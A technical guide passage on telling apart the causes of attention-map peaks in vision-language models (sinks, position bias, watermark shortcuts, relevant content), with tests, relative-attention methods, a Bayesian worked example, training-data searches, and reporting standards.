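Equalizer reduced errors on the original test set from 12.8% to 7.0% and the share of women described with the wrong gender from 34.1% to 13.0%. Its maps also fell on people more often. For the word "man", the most important square in the occlusion test was on a person in 51.1% of cases, up from 40.4%. The method changes the training objective as well as the pictures, so these results show that training can reduce the dependence on context, but they do not identify which association originally caused it.

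The covered pictures also show a bias that a map could miss. When the person was covered, models trained without the penalty for covered people used male words more than three times as often as female ones. Even the full Equalizer used male words about twice as often. A general preference for "man" can come from word frequency in the captions, even if no object in the picture attracts attention.

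## Tests that tell the causes apart

Suppose someone has redrawn a suspicious map with the actual attention shares instead of colours, in several layers, and the peak on the copyright notice is still there. Four explanations remain. The token may be an attention sink, the model may favour that position, it may have learned to attend to the notice from its training data, or the notice may be relevant to the question. They predict different results when the question, the picture or the model changes:

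| Test | Sink | Position bias | Shortcut | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the question | Peak stays | Peak stays | Peak often stays | Peak moves or fades |
| Use a blank or unrelated image | A peak remains, perhaps elsewhere | Peak stays in place | Peak disappears | Peak disappears |
| Shift, flip or pad the picture | Peak stays in place or moves to other plain background | Peak stays in place | Peak follows the detail | Peak follows the content |
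| Erase the detail but keep the patch | Peak usually stays | Peak stays | Peak fades | Peak fades if the detail was the evidence |
| Compare the token's key with the text sink's key | Same direction in most models with sinks | No match expected | No match expected | No match expected |
| Hide the region and watch the answer | Little change in most models | No more change than for other regions | Answer changes although the detail is not evidence | Answer gets worse |
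| Change only the language backbone | Peak may disappear | Peak may move if the numbering of positions changes | Peak stays if the encoder learned it | Peak usually stays |

No single test separates all four causes. In most rows, sinks give results similar to those of position bias, and shortcuts give results similar to those of relevant content. Each test also needs many images, because a single attention peak can move by chance.

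### Changing the question

The easiest test is to ask two different questions about the same picture. The investigator asks which animal the photograph shows, then asks about the weather, and compares the two attention maps. Song and Yoo take the strongest 5% of image tokens under each question and divide the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 2.6% on this measure.

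The test is most informative in a layer where attention to other parts of the picture changes with the question. Song and Yoo found that early and late layers tend to keep the same peaks whatever the question, so a peak that persists in one of those layers is weak evidence about its cause. In LLaVA-1.5, the peaks for different questions overlapped least in layer 24.

The two questions should also have similar lengths. *ConFoThinking* (2026) notes that attention can become diffuse when a question is long or contains redundant text, so a peak might fade for that reason alone.

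A peak that stays when the question changes is strong evidence against relevant content as the cause, but only weak evidence against a shortcut. A model that links the notice to horses may attend to it only when asked about animals, but one that has learned to read any text in a picture may attend to it whatever the question.

### Relative attention

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, turned the comparison between two questions into a map. (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model.) They run the model once with the real question q and once with the generic instruction q′, "Write a general description of the image." For each image region, they divide the first attention value by the second:

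A_rel(x, q) = A(x, q) / A(x, q′)

where x is the image and A is the attention from the position where the answer starts, averaged over the heads of a layer. A sink that gets the same attention both times has a relative attention of 1, however bright it was. A region that gets five times as much attention under the real question has a value of 5.

The method finds useful regions. In most layers of four models, including LLaVA-1.5, relative attention was higher in the box around the correct answer than in an average box of the same size, even when the model answered wrongly. Giving LLaVA-1.5 an enlarged crop of the region with the highest relative attention raised its accuracy on V\* from 42.4% to 62.3%, and on TextVQA from 47.8% to 55.2%.

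Other researchers subtract the generic map instead. For example, *Thinking Without Images* (2026) subtracts it and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Invented shares of in-image attention show how the two methods differ:

| Patch | Real question | Generic prompt | Ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink on the sky | 25% | 22% | 1.1 | 3 |
| Object in question | 2% | 0.4% | 5 | 1.6 |
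| Dim corner | 0.03% | 0.005% | 6 | 0.025 |

Subtraction leaves the sink as the brightest patch because a small relative change in a large value is still large. Division removes the sink but makes the dim corner the brightest, although it gets almost no attention. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing by Contrastive Attention*, reduce this problem by adding a constant λ to the denominator:

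Âⱼ = Aⱼ(question) / (Aⱼ(generic) + λ)

With λ = 0.1%, the object scores 4, the sink 1.1 and the corner 0.3. When Ge and colleagues cropped images using the contrasted map, division improved TextVQA accuracy by 9.33% relative to the original model, and subtraction improved it by 4.53%.

Both methods can remove real signal. If a photograph shows only a horse, the model may attend to the horse equally when asked to name the animal and when asked to describe the picture. The horse then has a relative attention of 1, although it is the evidence for the answer.

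Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the generic prompt favours no particular content. They support the assumption with the KL divergence of each map from even attention, Σⱼ rⱼ log(n rⱼ), which was 0.147 for the generic prompt and 0.812 for the questions. But a low value doesn't rule out a peak. On a grid of 576 tokens, the divergence is also 0.147 when one token receives 5.75% of the in-image attention, 33 times its even share, and the others split the rest equally. It is also unclear what dividing by a low-divergence map corrects, since dividing by a perfectly even one would leave the pattern unchanged.

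For someone looking for biased training data, the main danger of relative attention is that it may hide a watermark. If the watermark attracts attention under every prompt, that attention is removed along with the sinks. Other ways of subtracting a baseline can have the same effect. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) subtracts a dataset's average attention map from each vision encoder map to remove patterns that belong to the model. If most pictures in the dataset had a watermark in the same corner, the average would include attention to the watermark, which would be subtracted too.

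*R³Sieve* (2026) compares division and subtraction with a method that removes more. The method removes any part of the real question's attention that a weighted combination of the generic prompt's attention patterns can reproduce. This removes a sink even if its strength varies between prompts, but it would also remove a relevant region whose pattern matched one of the generic ones, however much the question increased attention to that region.

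Relative attention is therefore best shown beside the original map. If a peak appears only on the original map, both prompts produced it, and the investigator still has to find out whether it is a sink, a position effect or a watermark that always attracts attention.

### Changing the picture

A blank image removes all content, so any remaining concentration must come from the model or the preprocessing. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025) gave InstructBLIP a black canvas, asked it to describe the image, and computed each token's relevance by following its influence through the layers. Fewer than 10% of the image tokens accounted for more than half of the relevance. Other meaningless images and questions gave similar results.

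InstructBLIP's image tokens do not correspond to patches of the image, so this result shows a preference for certain tokens but not for a certain place. In a model with one token per patch, a peak that stays in the same place when the image is blank is strong evidence for a fixed sink or a position effect.

The opposite result is harder to interpret. CLIP's high-norm tokens tend to fall on plain background, and a blank image is all plain background, so the tokens may appear in different places. Unrelated photographs are a useful second comparison because they have ordinary content. If the lower left corner is bright in most of their attention maps, the notice probably isn't the cause.

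Shifting the picture helps distinguish attention to a position from attention to the content there. The shift should be a whole number of patches, or a multiple of 14 pixels in LLaVA-1.5 at its standard input size, because any other shift changes the mixture of pixels in each patch. Flipping the picture also moves the notice, but it reverses the letters, so a peak might disappear because the model can no longer read them. Adding a border makes the picture's contents smaller if the model then shrinks the picture to fit its input size.

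*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) gives an example of attention responding to content under such a test. Qwen3-VL-8B had to match a marked point in one picture with one of several candidate points in another. When the researchers moved the marker and left the second picture unchanged, attention became selective for the marker's new location, with a score of +0.052. The old location scored +0.009, so the content there still had some effect.

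Attention may follow a mark just as it would follow any other visible addition. The researchers also placed identical unlabelled markers at points matching the wrong candidates, and these attracted attention too. An investigator who moves a copyright notice should therefore also move a meaningless mark of similar size and contrast as a control. Strengthening the attention between the two pictures did not improve accuracy on two of the datasets, so even attention that follows the content may have little effect on the answer.

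Researchers can also test the effect of position without changing the picture. *Cross-Layer Vision Smoothing* (2025) gives all image tokens the same position number when it computes attention from the token the model is generating. If a peak in the bottom right corner fades under this change, its position probably contributed. However, the model was not trained with shared position numbers, so the test may also disturb its attention in other ways.

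A sink can look like a position effect in these tests. According to Zhang, Martin and colleagues, Pixtral-12B has one sink at the same place in the grid in nearly every layer, so shifting the image would not move it. The sink's key points in the text sink's direction, which distinguishes it from an ordinary position preference.

To test whether the detail itself attracts attention, the investigator replaces the notice with grass that matches its surroundings. This keeps the patch's position and the number of image tokens the same. As a control, the investigator makes an equally large edit to a patch of grass elsewhere. Adding the notice to pictures without one is a useful reverse test.

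### Setting the starting odds

Before running any test, an investigator can use the model's design to judge which causes are likely. Zhang, Martin and colleagues provide some relevant frequencies. In 100 photographs from V\*, they counted how many image tokens with at least 100 times their uniform share lay on the object in question, averaging over the upper half of the layers:

| Model | Language backbone | Strong peaks on the object |
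|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 2% |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 85% |

A strong peak is therefore usually irrelevant to the question in the first three models but usually relevant in InternVL3-8B. These frequencies apply to V\*, which has small objects in large pictures, and an investigator should adjust them for what the map shows. For example, a peak on empty sky is less likely to be relevant than an average peak, even in InternVL3-8B.

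The layer and image size also matter. In the Qwen3 backbones with strong sinks, the sinks appear about halfway through the layers and persist until the second-to-last one, so they are less likely to explain a peak in the first few layers. In Qwen3-VL-2B, sinks received 12% of the in-image attention on V\* at about 3,300 image tokens, but 17% to 20% on another benchmark at about 12,000 tokens.

The interpretation of a peak also depends on whether the model is known to attend more to that part of an image in general. For example, a peak in the bottom left corner is weaker evidence of a watermark if the model uses SigLIP, which tends to attend to that corner.

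### A worked example

Suppose an attention map peaks on a patch of sky with a faint watermark. The investigator considers four causes: a sink, position bias, a shortcut and relevant content. Here "shortcut" means that the model learned from a dataset artefact to attend to the watermark, even if its answer doesn't depend on the watermark. All numbers in this example are invented.

The investigator compares two models. The prior probability of a sink is 70% for the model whose backbone is known to produce sinks and 5% for the model whose backbone is known not to.

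The investigator then runs two tests. The peak stays when the question changes, and vanishes when the watermark is erased. For each cause, Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability by the probability of each result:

P(cause | results) ∝ P(cause) · P(peak stays | cause) · P(peak vanishes | cause)

The symbol ∝ means that the investigator divides the four products by their sum, so that they add up to 100%.

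| Cause | Start: model with sinks | Start: model without sinks | Peak stays with a new question | Peak vanishes without the watermark | End: model with sinks | End: model without sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 70% | 5% | 95% | 10% | 48% | 2% |
| Position bias | 15% | 25% | 95% | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| Shortcut | 10% | 45% | 60% | 90% | 39% | 83% |
| Relevant content | 5% | 25% | 10% | 80% | 3% | 7% |

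For the shortcut in the first model, the product is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.054. The four products add up to 0.139, so the shortcut's final probability is 0.054 / 0.139 ≈ 39%. The same calculation gives 83% for the second model. The maps and test results are identical for both models, so the difference comes entirely from what the investigator knew about them.

The first test lowers the probability of a shortcut in the first model from 10% to about 7%, because a sink is even more likely than a shortcut to persist when the question changes. The second test then raises it to 39%, because a sink would seldom disappear along with the watermark.

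Multiplying the probabilities of the two results assumes that the results are independent once the cause is known, which may be false. For example, some shortcuts respond to any lettering, and others respond to this watermark only when the question is about a particular object. The first kind is more likely to persist when the question changes and may also be more likely to disappear when the lettering is removed. The investigator would then have to treat the two kinds as separate causes or estimate the probability of both results together.

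The probabilities for the sink also need to be chosen carefully, because an edit can move a sink to another patch of sky. If a sink vanished from the edited patch 30% of the time instead of 10%, the final probability of a shortcut would be only 20% in the first model, but still 81% in the second. The control edit on plain sky helps estimate how often a sink vanishes from an edited patch.

Checking the token's key would be a good next test for the first model. If the key doesn't point in the text sink's direction, the probability of the shortcut rises from 39% to 71%. This assumes that the same result occurs with 5% of sinks and 90% of peaks with another cause, and that it is independent of the other results.

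These percentages concern only the cause of the peak. To find out whether the answer depends on the watermark, the investigator has to remove the watermark and see whether the answer changes.

### What to ask of the training data

If the tests favour a learned response, the next step is to look for its source, starting with how common the pattern is in each of the model's training datasets, including the vision encoder's.

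The second is whether captions or answers mention the pattern, since captions that repeat visible words can teach a model to read lettering in general. If a notice appears mostly on horse photographs and no caption mentions it, it is more plausible that the model has linked the notice to horses.

The third test is whether the pattern is correlated with the label, which in data for vision-language models may be an answer or a word in a caption. Suppose a collection has 500 horse photographs and 9,500 others, and 100 of the horse photographs have a notice. If 95 of the others also have one, 51% of the photographs with a notice show a horse, compared with 5% of all photographs. If 1,900 of the others have one, the figure is 5%, and the notice gives no information about whether a photograph shows a horse. Counting notices in the horse photographs alone would not distinguish these cases, because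 the count is 100 in both.

The fourth is how the pictures were filtered, cropped and shrunk before training. Filters can make a pattern more common, as CLIP's filter probably did with visible text in LAION, or remove most examples of it. Cropping a 3:2 photograph to a square cuts off a third of its width, possibly including the corner with the notice. Shrinking can make the notice unreadable, since letters 20 pixels high in a photograph 3,000 pixels wide are just over two pixels high when the picture is reduced to 336 pixels wide. The original files may therefore contain a pattern that the model hardly ever received.

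### Searching open datasets

The simplest search is for words in the captions, but it misses patterns that nobody described. Programs such as clip-retrieval search by content instead. They store a CLIP vector for every picture and return the pictures whose vectors are closest to the vector of a given text or example image. An investigator can enter a picture of the watermark and inspect the matches.

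These searches are better for finding examples than for estimating how common a pattern is. CLIP's vectors summarise whole pictures, so a small notice may have little effect on them. CLIP also responds strongly to visible words, so a search for "copyright notice" may favour pictures where those words are easy to read.

LAION-5B, which includes LAION-2B, came with an estimate of how likely each picture is to contain a watermark. Researchers can use these estimates to compare how often watermarks appear in pictures whose captions mention horses and in other pictures. The detector makes errors, so they should also check a sample by hand. A search today may not cover exactly what an older model learned from, because LAION provides links rather than pictures, and some links no longer work. LAION also withdrew the original collection in 2023, after researchers found links to child sexual abuse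 material, and released a cleaned version in 2024.

A random sample gives a better estimate of how often a pattern occurs. If an investigator inspects 3,000 random pictures and finds no examples, the true rate is probably below about 0.1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size). A sample drawn only from captions about horses is more useful for testing whether the pattern is linked to horses.

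### When the training data are secret

Many developers don't publish their training data, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the template the European Commission issued in July 2025, providers have to name large public datasets and describe other sources, such as licensed data, user data and synthetic data. For content collected from websites, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. Providers of models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

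These summaries can help narrow a search. If a provider lists a stock photo site whose previews have watermarks, an investigator can sample that site and see which subjects the watermark appears on. But the summaries don't include individual pictures or captions, or show how often a pattern occurred with a label, so a listed site is weak evidence for a particular shortcut. Sites missing from the list may also have supplied some of the data.

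An investigator can also test an open model with the same vision encoder. If that encoder alone responds to the watermark, the response may have come from the encoder's original training. Investigators can compare backbones in a similar way by using the two InternVL models that share an encoder. Without access to the training data or a retraining experiment, they can show that a model depends on a watermark but can only suggest where it learned to do so.

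### When the model does not expose its attention

Closed models usually return only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens, so nobody outside the company can draw their attention maps. Outside investigators therefore have no peak to explain, but they can still test whether the answer depends on a detail of the input.

Sadanandan and Behzadan's occlusion test on CheXagent gave clearly different results on two collections of X-rays. On one, hiding the marked area lowered the model's margin by only 0.038 more than hiding a random area did (95% confidence interval −0.025 to 0.100). On the other, the difference was 0.568 with grey filling and 0.692 with blur.

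Methods that hide many random areas at once can fail. RISE averages the output over hundreds of randomly masked pictures to estimate which areas matter. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that its maps for the MedGemma models were nearly uniform, because random masking hardly changed the models' answers. When investigators suspect a particular detail, editing it directly is likely to be a more sensitive test.

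If the model returns only text, investigators can count how often its answers change. Suppose they take 200 photographs with a copyright notice and make two edited versions of each, one with the notice removed and one with an equally large edit elsewhere as a control. In 30 photographs, the answer changes only when the notice is removed, and in 6 it changes only after the control edit. If the two edits had the same effect, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 such experiments. The investigators should also send the unedited photographs twice, because some models give varying answers to the same input.

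A notice can be too small for the model to read. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues tested GPT-4o on questions whose answers took up less than 0.5% of the picture. Its accuracy rose from 65.8% to 75.6% when they added an enlarged crop of the area containing the answer. If erasing a tiny notice has no effect, investigators can repeat the test with a larger one. This would show how the model responds to larger notices, not that the original one influenced its answer.

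### What a report should contain

Someone else should be able to repeat the test and see how much of the conclusion depends on judgement. A report of an attention peak as evidence of bias should therefore include:

1. The exact model version, the date of the test, the prompts, and how the software resized, cropped or padded the pictures.
2. The layers, heads and query tokens behind the map, and any baseline that the investigators divided by or subtracted.
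3. The peak's in-image share, the number of image tokens and the image's share of all attention, along with the unscaled map.
4. The number of pictures, how the investigators chose them, and how many did not show the peak.
5. Every test they ran, including those that found nothing, with the results for control edits.
6. The starting odds and the reasons for them, with a calculation that shows how the result changes under other reasonable odds.
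7. The effect of the suspect detail on the answer, separately from its effect on attention.
8. Which training data they searched, how they searched them, and how often the pattern appeared with and without the label.

The conclusion should match the evidence. If removing the notice also removes the peak, that supports the conclusion that attention responds to the notice. If the removal also changes the answers more than control edits do, that supports the conclusion that the model uses the notice. Blaming the training data requires evidence about those data, ideally from retraining the model without the pattern.
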